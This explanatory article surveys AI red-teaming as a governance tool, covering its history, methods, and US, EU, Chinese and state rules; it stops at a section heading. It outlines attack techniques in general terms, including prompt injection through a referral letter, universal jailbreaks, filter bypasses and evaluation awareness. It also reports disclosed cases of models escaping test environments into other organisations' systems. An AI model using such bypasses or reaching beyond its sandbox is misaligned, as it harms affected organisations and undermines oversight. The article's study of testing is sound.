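# Voluntary red-teaming as a governance instrument for high-risk AI: what it can and cannot establish

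## What red-teaming is and how it is carried out

Red-teaming is structured testing in which people try to make a system fail or cause harm, as an opponent or a careless user might. In artificial intelligence (AI), they often test a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. A typical attempt involves getting it to write instructions for a weapon or reveal someone's private data. Developers test their own products this way and sometimes bring in outsiders. Governments ask for such tests in pledges and laws. Red-team reports, the written accounts of these tests, often circulate as evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Their value as evidence depends heavily on choices made during the process, most of which readers of the reports never see.

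### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, which used blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The red team's job was to think like the adversary, because planners otherwise tend to assume that an adversary shares their own values and ways of making decisions. A red-teaming glossary from the University at Albany (2019) calls this bias "mirror-imaging".

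The idea spread to computer security. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency (NSA) began sending teams to attack classified systems and report the weaknesses. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) draws on declassified documents to describe a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces. Using off-the-shelf equipment, the team broke into Defense Department networks deeply enough to degrade military command and control. The exercise had lasting effects, and the department set up its first joint cyber command the following year.

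Researchers began red-teaming language models around 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to attack the company's models and published 38,961 of the attempts. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) used a second model to generate the attacks. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a public competition at the hacker conference DEF CON, where thousands of people signed up to test eight models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) later pointed out that writing clever prompts for a chatbot is more like stress-testing software than breaking into a network.

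*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a small change to the code often closes a security hole, whereas many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. For example, researchers have spent more than a decade trying to defend image classifiers against images altered to fool them, and have made little progress.

### What the word covers

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". Under this definition, the testing often takes place in a controlled environment and with the developer, and the flaws include discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White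 House, 2025), but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still uses the first sentence of the definition in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*.

That definition is loose. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy observed that it extends well beyond security and does not strictly require anyone to act like an attacker. Majumdar and colleagues would broaden it further by having red teams ask, before development begins, whether the problem needs AI at all. By contrast, participants at a workshop that CSET (2025) reported on generally agreed that adversarial methods are central to the practice, but also that there are no settled best practices. *Organization Matters* (2025) finds the label applied to work as different as probing for cyber vulnerabilities, checking a classifier for discrimination and searching for harmful text. Two companies that both report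 having "red-teamed" a product may therefore have done quite different things.

Policy documents confuse red-teaming with several similar methods. To see how they differ, suppose a hospital wants to install a triage assistant, a language-model program that reads a patient's typed description of symptoms and suggests how urgently a nurse should see that patient.

| Method | Question | Question for the triage assistant |
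|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How well does the system do on a fixed set of tasks? | On a thousand past cases, how often does its rating match the correct one? |
| Red-teaming | Can someone make it fail, and how? | Can a certain way of describing a heart attack lead it to answer "not urgent"? |
| Penetration test | Can an intruder get past the security features? | Can an outsider reach the patient records behind it? |
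| Audit | Does the system or company meet stated criteria? | Does the hospital keep the records and error rates that its own policy demands? |
| Impact assessment | Whom could the use of the system affect, and how? | What happens to patients who write poor English once the assistant replaces a nurse's first look? |

A benchmark measures a system against expectations that someone wrote down beforehand. *Red Teaming AI* (Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli, 2024) explains that red-teaming also looks for behaviour that nobody expected. But red-teaming gives poor estimates of frequency. A tester who finds one phrasing that makes a system miss a heart attack has shown that the failure can happen, but has learned almost nothing about how many patients will write that way. A risk assessment needs both the harm and its likelihood, so a red-team finding can supply only part of it.

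Red-teaming most closely resembles penetration testing. NIST's glossary entry *penetration testing* describes evaluators who mimic real attacks to get around a system's security features. The triage assistant could pass such a test and still send a stroke patient home. An audit ends in a judgement on whether the system meets the audit's criteria, and an auditor may use a red-team report as part of the evidence.

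### One exercise from start to finish

The hospital first specifies what it wants tested. The assistant consists of a vendor's language model, a page of standing instructions, a filter that blocks certain answers, and a screen where the nurse sees the suggestion. Testers can attack the model alone or the whole system. The hospital should record the version of every part, since the vendor may replace the model next month, and the results would then describe software no longer in use. According to CSET, most exercises test a single model in isolation, which takes less time but misses failures that arise between the parts.

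The team next decides which harm it fears and who might cause it. The hospital's worst case might be that the assistant rates an emergency as routine. A frightened patient could cause this by leaving out the one symptom that matters, and someone with a grudge could do so by hiding instructions to the model in a referral letter that the assistant will read. A patient who exaggerates to jump the queue would cause a different harm by delaying care for everyone else waiting. Security teams call this step threat modelling, and AI teams seem to neglect it. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red-teaming, in which the AI papers reported no planning stage before the attack. The choice of targets also limits what a test can find. Fazelpour and colleagues warn that a system can appear free of discrimination if nobody asks the team to look for it,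 while an overly rigid list of targets discourages testers from looking anywhere else.

The hospital then needs testers. Fazelpour and colleagues argue that engineers from a rival company, academics and advocates for underserved patients would each look for different problems in a healthcare chatbot. Recruiting more testers does not guarantee this range. Ganguli and colleagues had more than 300 workers, but about 50 of them produced some 80% of the attacks, and the researchers did not know what expertise any of them had. To test a triage system, the team needs emergency nurses. It may also include a third-party evaluator, meaning a tester from outside the company that built the system, whether or not that company pays them. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company with access close to that of its senior staff.

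Organisers have to settle access and time before testing starts. Testers might see only the patient's screen, or they might also see the assistant's standing instructions and logs. They might test the assistant with its safeguards (the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that protect against harmful use) on or off. CSET suggests testing both versions when the aim is to learn how well the safeguards work, since only the comparison shows what they add. Rules of engagement, a practice borrowed from cybersecurity, would put live patient records off limits. Outsiders who test without an invitation may want a safe harbour, a promise or law that shields good-faith testers from lawsuits and account bans. Organisers must also decide how long the team should pursue an attack that keeps failing, because a team with two days will give up sooner than a determined attacker.

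The attack can be an ordinary conversation. In the Anthropic study, each worker wrote a short plan, then talked with a model without knowing which of several versions it was. At every turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave two chances per turn to catch a harmful reply. At the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Triage testers could work in much the same way, describing the same heart attack as indigestion, in slang, or as a worried relative would.

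Programs can red-team at a scale people cannot. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, a model generated half a million questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply from the target model. But training the attacking model with rewards for successful attacks made its questions repetitive, and in one version 78% of them contained the word "invisible". Manual and automatic attacks revealed different kinds of failure, which is a good reason to use both.

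This effort to bring out a system's strongest performance or worst behaviour is called elicitation. It depends partly on the harness, the software around the model during the test, including its prompts, tools, memory and number of retries. A weak harness can make a capable model look harmless. Testers of safeguards especially value finding a universal jailbreak, one attack pattern that works across many different harmful requests. A newer complication is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave differently.

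Someone must then decide which recorded answers count as failures. If the assistant tells a man with chest pain to see a doctor tomorrow, two nurses may well disagree about how bad that is. The usual summary figure, the attack success rate, is the share of attempts judged successful, so it depends on how such disagreements are settled. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. They then ran eight common automated evaluators on the same set of answers from two versions of Llama, Meta's language model, under one type of attack. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One evaluator gave a rate of 4.4% for the older model and 1.9% for the newer, a gap that could be due to chance, while another reversed the order, with 3.5% and 7.7%.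 A single human labeller found little difference between the two models. Some of the spread came from errors, such as one tool flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. The rest came largely from different definitions of success, since some evaluators count any answer that is not a refusal and others count only answers that could plausibly hurt someone.

A useful red-team report on the triage assistant would list the version tested, the assumed attackers, the testers' backgrounds, their hours and access, the rule for counting a failure, and the failures found. A report is clean if it lists no serious failure within its scope.

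The hospital and the vendor then fix what they can. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each finding, rank it by risk, repair it, and check that the repair has not caused a new problem. Without these steps, they argue, the exercise is only for show. The check matters because a simple fix can hide another kind of failure. Ganguli and colleagues tried a method that generated sixteen replies to each message and kept the two that a scoring model ranked least harmful. The resulting models were the hardest to attack, but they tended to avoid harm by being evasive. Similarly, a triage assistant that sent everyone to the emergency room would never miss a heart attack, but it would be useless for sorting patients. The retest should therefore repeat the old attacks, try some new ones, and run the ordinary cases again. If no repair to the model works, the hospital can still have a nurse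 review each suggestion before it reaches the patient.

### Three reasons to run the same test

Policy often treats red-teaming as if it had one purpose. It has at least three, and they pull the exercise in different directions.

The oldest purpose of red-teaming is to find flaws and fix them. NIST's glossary entry *red team* defines the team's objective as improving an organisation's security by showing its defenders what attacks can do and which defences work. For this purpose, a test that finds twenty failures has gone well. The vendor's own engineers can run the test in private, and it hardly matters whether anyone could repeat it.

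Red-teaming has to meet heavier demands when it is used to show others that a system is acceptable. The hospital's board did not watch the testing, so it has to judge from a document how hard the testers tried and what they left out, and the evidence it is offered is the absence of failures. CSET warns that people often mistake red-teaming for a guarantee, when it only indicates how a system might fail. A vendor also has some reason to recruit gentler testers when it wants a document for customers, whereas it has every reason to recruit the harshest it can find when it wants bugs to fix.

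Unlike those two purposes, holding a company to account requires someone outside the company who can set the questions and act on the answers. Fazelpour and colleagues object that loosely defined voluntary tests let companies certify themselves and control how others might hold them responsible. One exercise can serve more than one of these purposes, but a vendor does not become accountable by publishing a summary of its private search for bugs.

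### Which systems, and who decides

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A high-risk application is a use of AI that can seriously affect people's health, safety, rights or livelihood, such as diagnosis, hiring or lending. The 2023 order, published in the Federal Register, described large general models that could escape human control, power cyberattacks or help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons. In a separate passage, it singled out fields such as healthcare, financial services and housing, where a mistake could harm a patient or cost a consumer money.

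Frontier models and high-risk applications overlap, but they are not the same. A hospital triage assistant is a high-risk application whether it runs on a frontier model or on a small, specialised one. The two call for quite different tests and expertise. Testers who know virology or hacking examine a frontier model for rare, catastrophic misuse by people who mean harm. With a triage assistant, the danger lies mostly in routine errors, perhaps concentrated in one group of patients. CSET notes that conversations about red-teaming often leave out specialised systems.

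Red-teaming is voluntary when a company can decline it without breaking a law, even if the company has publicly promised to do it. It is required when a statute or regulator demands it. Contracts fall in between, since a hospital can refuse to buy an assistant that nobody has red-teamed, even if the law allows its sale. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* raises a weakness of voluntary schemes in discussing the framework in US Executive Order 14409, which is that models go unexamined if major developers decline to take part.

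## What laws and pledges ask for

As of early December 2026, no US federal law requires a private company to red-team an AI model before releasing it. Congress has bills on the subject pending but has passed none. Companies have instead signed pledges, and a few states have passed laws, including one in Texas that rewards companies for testing. The European Union (EU) and China require tests, though of very different kinds.

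| Instrument | Who must comply | Testing | Testers | Disclosure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies at first, later 16 | Red-teaming for misuse, security and societal risks | Staff and outsiders | Public report with test results | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies at first | Red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Staff and outsiders | Public safety framework | None |
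| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Checks on internal controls | Internal team and outside auditor | Reports to a board committee | None |
| Texas AI law, in force | Developers and deployers | Optional, but can support a legal defence | Company's choice | Records if the attorney general demands them | Up to $200,000 per violation, more if it continues |
| Colorado's 2024 act, repealed | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Optional, but could have supported a defence | Company's choice | Discrimination reported to the attorney general | Never took effect |
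| California's SB 53, in force | Large frontier developers | Developer's own choice of risk assessment | Developer's choice | Public framework and summary of results | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Much as in California | Developer's choice | Much as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, in force | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Adversarial testing | Provider, often with outsiders | Documents for the EU's AI Office | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million |
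| EU AI Act, high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Tests against measures set in advance | Usually the provider | Documents for regulators | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million |
| China's generative AI rules, in force | Public services that could sway opinion | Set questions before launch | Provider or a hired firm | Results filed with the regulator | Suspension of the service, among others |

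### Promises without penalties

Seven companies made the best-known promise to red-team on 21 July 2023. Hogan Lovells' *White House announces AI companies' voluntary commitments to address AI-related risks* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.

The first commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". The companies agreed to pay particular attention to whether a model lowers the barriers to chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and to how it could help hackers. They would also study what happens when a model uses tools or controls physical equipment, whether it can copy itself, and whether it discriminates. Independent experts would take part in the red-teaming. The companies would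 publish a report on each significant new model, including the results of adversarial testing.

It would be hard to show that a company had broken this promise, because the text sets no minimum number of hours, no level of access for outsiders and no qualifications for testers, and it names no result that should stop a release. A company that gave two academics a weekend with its model could fairly say that it had done external red-teaming. A separate commitment has companies offer prizes or bounties to outsiders who report problems, on the grounds that weaknesses may remain "even after robust red-teaming".

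The promise also covers a narrow set of models. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. On a literal reading, such a commitment doesn't apply to a new model that only matches a rival's. It would cover the hospital's triage assistant only if the underlying model were the most powerful yet, and even then the model's developer, not the hospital, would have made the promise.

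The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The administration that collected the commitments has left office, but no such federal regulations exist, so by their own terms the commitments still apply, though companies have kept them unevenly.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments gave red-teaming a larger role. Sixteen companies signed them on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments. The signatories included Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI as well as the large American companies. They promised internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats". Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out the level of risk it would consider intolerable. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model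 if they could not keep its risks below that level.

If a red team found something alarming, the company would owe the public only a report under the 2023 commitments, while under the Seoul commitments the finding could, in principle, stop a release. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether the evidence shows that a model has crossed one. Because the red-teaming promise emphasizes severe threats, it also leaves out most errors in medicine, hiring and lending.

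### The 2026 Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" here is the president's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), although "superintelligence" usually means a machine far more capable than people.

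webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through the document's "four layers of controls and audits". Each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should keep models from breaking into computer systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls. All of them report to an independent committee of the company's board.

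Neither red-teaming nor adversarial testing appears in that account of the four layers, but an auditor could still use them. An auditor who wants to know whether a filter blocks requests for weapons could attack the filter, which would be red-teaming whatever the contract called it. The auditor could instead read the company's logs, interview its engineers and confirm that the filter is switched on. Both approaches seem to fit the Accord's wording, but they would support very different conclusions.

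In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) links the line about models breaking into systems to recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond the test environment. Testing a capable model can therefore cause harm, yet none of the four layers deals specifically with how to contain a test.

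The Accord is also weaker than the 2023 commitments on publication. In 2023 the companies promised to publish the results of adversarial testing. According to webindia123, reports from the new layers go to the board. The signatories expect the arrangement to give the public confidence, but webindia123's account includes no promise to publish anything.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the Accord. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads this as keeping open the possibility of a tougher federal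 regime.

The original document had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance.

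These are deadlines for setting up a system of checks. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that signs a contract with an auditor on 30 December will have met the auditor deadline before anyone has examined a model, and it will have hired that auditor itself.

### What the US government may see

For about fifteen months, the federal government required developers of the largest AI models to report how those models had performed in red-team tests. President Biden imposed the requirement through Executive Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. The order did not set out a general programme of tests that every model had to pass. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the reporting requirement.

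Participation is voluntary under his own order of 2 June 2026, Executive Order 14409. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

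Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. The paper calls it voluntary in form but stresses how much machinery the order builds. The order's main testing tool is a classified benchmark, which can measure how well a model hacks without showing whether a determined user can get past the safeguards meant to stop it from hacking. Government staff might try to bypass those safeguards during their 30 days of access, though the order does not tell them to.

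*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House in early August 2026 and left with a new voluntary framework. The government has kept the rules private, so a hospital choosing between two models cannot tell what testing either went through.

### A legal defence for companies that look

A company that tests its own product takes a legal risk. Suppose a firm sells a program that ranks job applicants, and its red team finds that the program gives lower scores to people with imperfect English. If a regulator later sues, the document showing that the firm knew about the problem may be the best evidence against it, so a cautious lawyer might advise the firm not to test.

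Some legislators have tried to remove this incentive by giving companies a defence for violations they find themselves. Colorado's AI act of May 2024 (SB 24-205) had the more careful version. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. If the attorney general sued, a company could escape liability if it had discovered and cured the violation through adversarial testing or red-teaming, feedback it had encouraged, or internal review. It also had to be following a recognised risk-management framework, such as NIST's, and had the burden of proving all this.

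This is called an affirmative defence, and the company can use it without denying that the program discriminated. In the hiring example, it would produce the red team's report, the record of the repair and evidence that it followed the framework. If a journalist had discovered the discrimination and the company had no testing or feedback of its own to point to, the defence would fail. The act thus gave companies a reason to find problems early rather than wait for someone else to report them.

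No company ever used the Colorado defence. The legislature postponed the act from 1 February to 30 June 2026, then repealed and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since 1 January 2026, and its version is looser. A defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing". Feedback from others and following state agencies' guidelines also qualify. So does an internal review, provided that the company substantially complies with NIST's framework or a comparable one. The clause on testing has no such condition, and it does not expressly require the company to repair what it found, as Colorado would have. A court might still read a duty to repair into it, since elsewhere the act gives companies 60 days to cure a violation after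 the attorney general notifies them.

The Texas defence may be of limited value, because the act mostly prohibits deliberate conduct. For example, it bans building or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and states that unequal effects alone do not prove such intent. A firm whose red team finds an accidental bias has probably not violated the act, so it has little need of a defence. Colorado's act also covered careless discrimination, so an unexpected test result would have had legal consequences under it.

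Penalties in Texas range from $10,000 for a violation the company could have cured to $200,000 for one it could not, plus daily fines for a continuing violation. Only the attorney general can sue. These sums are small for a large company, which limits how much testing the defence is likely to encourage.

Laws also differ on whether a company must report the problems it finds. The Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, an older American scheme, waives the punitive part of a fine for companies that find their own pollution violations through systematic audits. In return, they generally have to report the violation within 21 days and correct it within 60. Colorado's 2024 act had a similar duty to tell the attorney general about discovered discrimination within 90 days. The Texas defence requires no report, so a company can keep a finding private and disclose it only if the state sues.

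Both defences apply to violations that a company finds, so a report of no violations does not qualify it for either one. Such a report might help the company argue that it took reasonable care, but how much it should help depends on how hard the testers tried, and neither law sets a minimum effort.

### Duties to describe the testing

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When the company releases a new frontier model,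 it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much third-party evaluators took part.

The act does not require red-teaming. A company that used no outside testers could comply by saying so. But the act does require companies to follow their own published frameworks, and it bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company's framework promises two weeks of external red-teaming before each release, skipping it breaks the law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This gives voluntary promises some of the force that the 2023 commitments lacked, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

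New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

Both laws concern catastrophic harm from frontier models. Neither would require anything of the maker of the hospital's triage assistant unless it were also a large frontier developer. Even then, the required summary would cover mass-casualty risks but not missed heart attacks.

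### The European duty to test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act contains the clearest legal duty to do adversarial testing. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for models capable enough to do harm across the EU's market. The act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to identify and reduce systemic risks.

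This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duty with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 55 leaves most of the practical choices open, including how long the testing should last and who should do it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, settles some of these. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that declines must still comply with Article 55 by other means and show the Commission how it does so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta declined.

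The Code lists red-teaming as an acceptable evaluation method, along with benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps a human user. Signatories commit to eliciting a model's capabilities as well as a realistic attacker could, which addresses the weakness of a half-hearted test. They also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. They send the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, a report on the model's risks and the measures taken.

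Most of this information stays with the regulator. The act requires the provider to keep a detailed description of its adversarial testing and hand it over on request, and the Code calls for public summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but a hospital that buys access to the model has no comparable right.

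### What high-risk applications face instead

The EU AI Act covers the triage assistant under separate rules for high-risk systems, which include those used to triage emergency patients, choose job applicants and assess people's creditworthiness. Providers of these systems must run a risk-management process throughout the system's life and test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but the act does not impose a general duty to red-team.

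The triage assistant's vendor might decide beforehand that the program may miss no more than one heart attack in a thousand, then measure whether it meets that standard. Such a measurement is more useful than red-teaming for routine errors. The vendor also has to check its data for quality and possible biases, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. A public hospital would have to assess the effects on patients' fundamental rights before using the system.

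Some of the rules nevertheless come close to requiring red-teaming. Providers must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as a patient exaggerating symptoms to be seen sooner. They must also protect the system, where appropriate, against inputs designed to fool it and against tampering with its training data. A provider probably could not show that such protections work without having someone try to defeat them. For most uses on the list, providers can assess their own compliance, so they would usually decide how hard the testers try.

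None of this is binding yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. The date for AI in products covered by existing EU safety law, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. A triage assistant that also counts as a medical device could get the later date. The EU therefore already enforces adversarial testing for the model underlying the hospital's system, but the rules for the system patients encounter are still a year or more away.

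### China's test before release

China comes closest to making companies pass a test before they can launch. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the regulator must accept the filing before the company can launch the service.

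A technical document from February 2024, succeeded by a national standard in November 2025, set numerical requirements for the assessment. The provider, or a firm it hires, builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination, commercial violations and content against "core socialist values". It tests the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from the bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer, a limit meant to stop companies from passing with a model that refuses everything.

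That last rule addresses the evasiveness that Ganguli and colleagues saw in the models they found hardest to attack, and no American or European instrument has a numerical equivalent. But a fixed bank of questions with a pass mark is closer to a benchmark than to red-teaming. A model can answer all 2,000 questions acceptably and still give way to a user who spends an hour rephrasing a request. The test also partly measures political obedience, so a foreign hospital can learn little from a pass about whether the model is safe for patients. A company that launches without complying risks a warning, an order to correct the problem or the suspension of its service.

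## The case for voluntary testing led by developers

China's regulator tells a provider how many questions to put to its model and how many answers must be acceptable. US officials have mostly avoided such requirements. In its June 2026 order, the White House attributed America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". When President Trump announced the Accord that September, he told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", as Rugaber and colleagues reported. On this view, the companies that build AI systems should decide how to test them, bring in outsiders where that helps, and work with the government by agreement.

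Many of the arguments for this view come from people who do the testing. Microsoft's AI red team, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which large developers share safety practices, have described how they work and why. They seldom argue against legislation in their technical papers, but OpenAI did so in a letter to the White House science office in March 2025. In it, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed that the government work with AI companies on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". OpenAI gave up that position for frontier models in September 2026, but the administration has kept to voluntary arrangements.

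### Knowing the system and fixing it

A developer knows how it trained a model, where earlier versions failed and what the new one will probably do better. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is why internal teams generally make the first decisions about what to test. An outsider with an early version may spend days on a fault that the next version no longer has.

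Some tests also need equipment that few outsiders own. Anyone can download and retrain OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, so the company wanted to know whether an attacker could turn them into capable assistants for biological or cyber attacks. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the major AI companies could run such training at the necessary scale. OpenAI therefore ran the experiments itself and had outside evaluators review its methods and results over several weeks. Their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

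The developer can also change the product. Ahmad and colleagues describe how testers of the image generator DALL-E got past its filters against sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of things that merely look like the forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice in its replies. OpenAI then built safeguards against this and an automatic check for it.

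But Ahmad and colleagues offer these cases as examples of what *external* red-teaming achieves. The cases show that a developer has to take part in the repair, but not that it should choose the testers or decide when they have done enough. Only the vendor of the hospital's triage assistant may be able to retrain the model, but an emergency nurse who works for the hospital could find the missed heart attack just as well as the vendor's staff.

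### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of how an internal team works. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products. The team only looks for problems, and separate product teams have the resources to fix them.

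The red team starts with the harm a product could do where people will use it, then works backwards to the ways someone could cause that harm. The same language model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patient records, and a failure with the patient records would matter far more.

Simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. One model that accepted both text and images usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when testers wrote the instructions across a picture. In a video-processing application, testers found a flaw they would have missed if they had examined only the language model: an outdated software component would have let an attacker use a specially made video file to reach internal systems. The product team updated the component and cut it off from the network.

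Some of the tests involved no attacker. Testers checked how a chatbot responded to users in distress by playing them, including one grieving a loved one and one who spoke of self-harm. They also tested an image generator for gender bias by describing people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their genders, running each description 50 times and labelling the images by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user stumbles on it than when an attacker works to extract it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker. Their point applies to the triage assistant, which is most likely to harm a patient who describes the symptoms badly.

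The team also built PyRIT, a free tool that generates attacks and scores the replies. Running an attack many times gives some idea of how often it succeeds. But the team found automatic scoring unreliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, and had to bring in experts to judge the replies.

The last lesson is that the work never ends. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that for any output a language model has some chance of producing, there is a long enough prompt that will elicit it. They therefore aim to make an attack take more resources than it is worth, through repeated rounds of attack and repair, as Microsoft did with its Phi-3 family of models. This is perhaps the best practical argument for a permanent team inside the company, since an inspector who visits once before release can't sustain that cycle.

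Critics such as Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively "behind closed doors" to make AI safer. They object to presenting it as a cure for every possible risk, which they think comes close to "security theater". Microsoft's paper doesn't establish how well this private work succeeds. It describes individual repairs, but doesn't count the products that Microsoft delayed because of a finding or released with a known fault.

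### Why supporters distrust mandates

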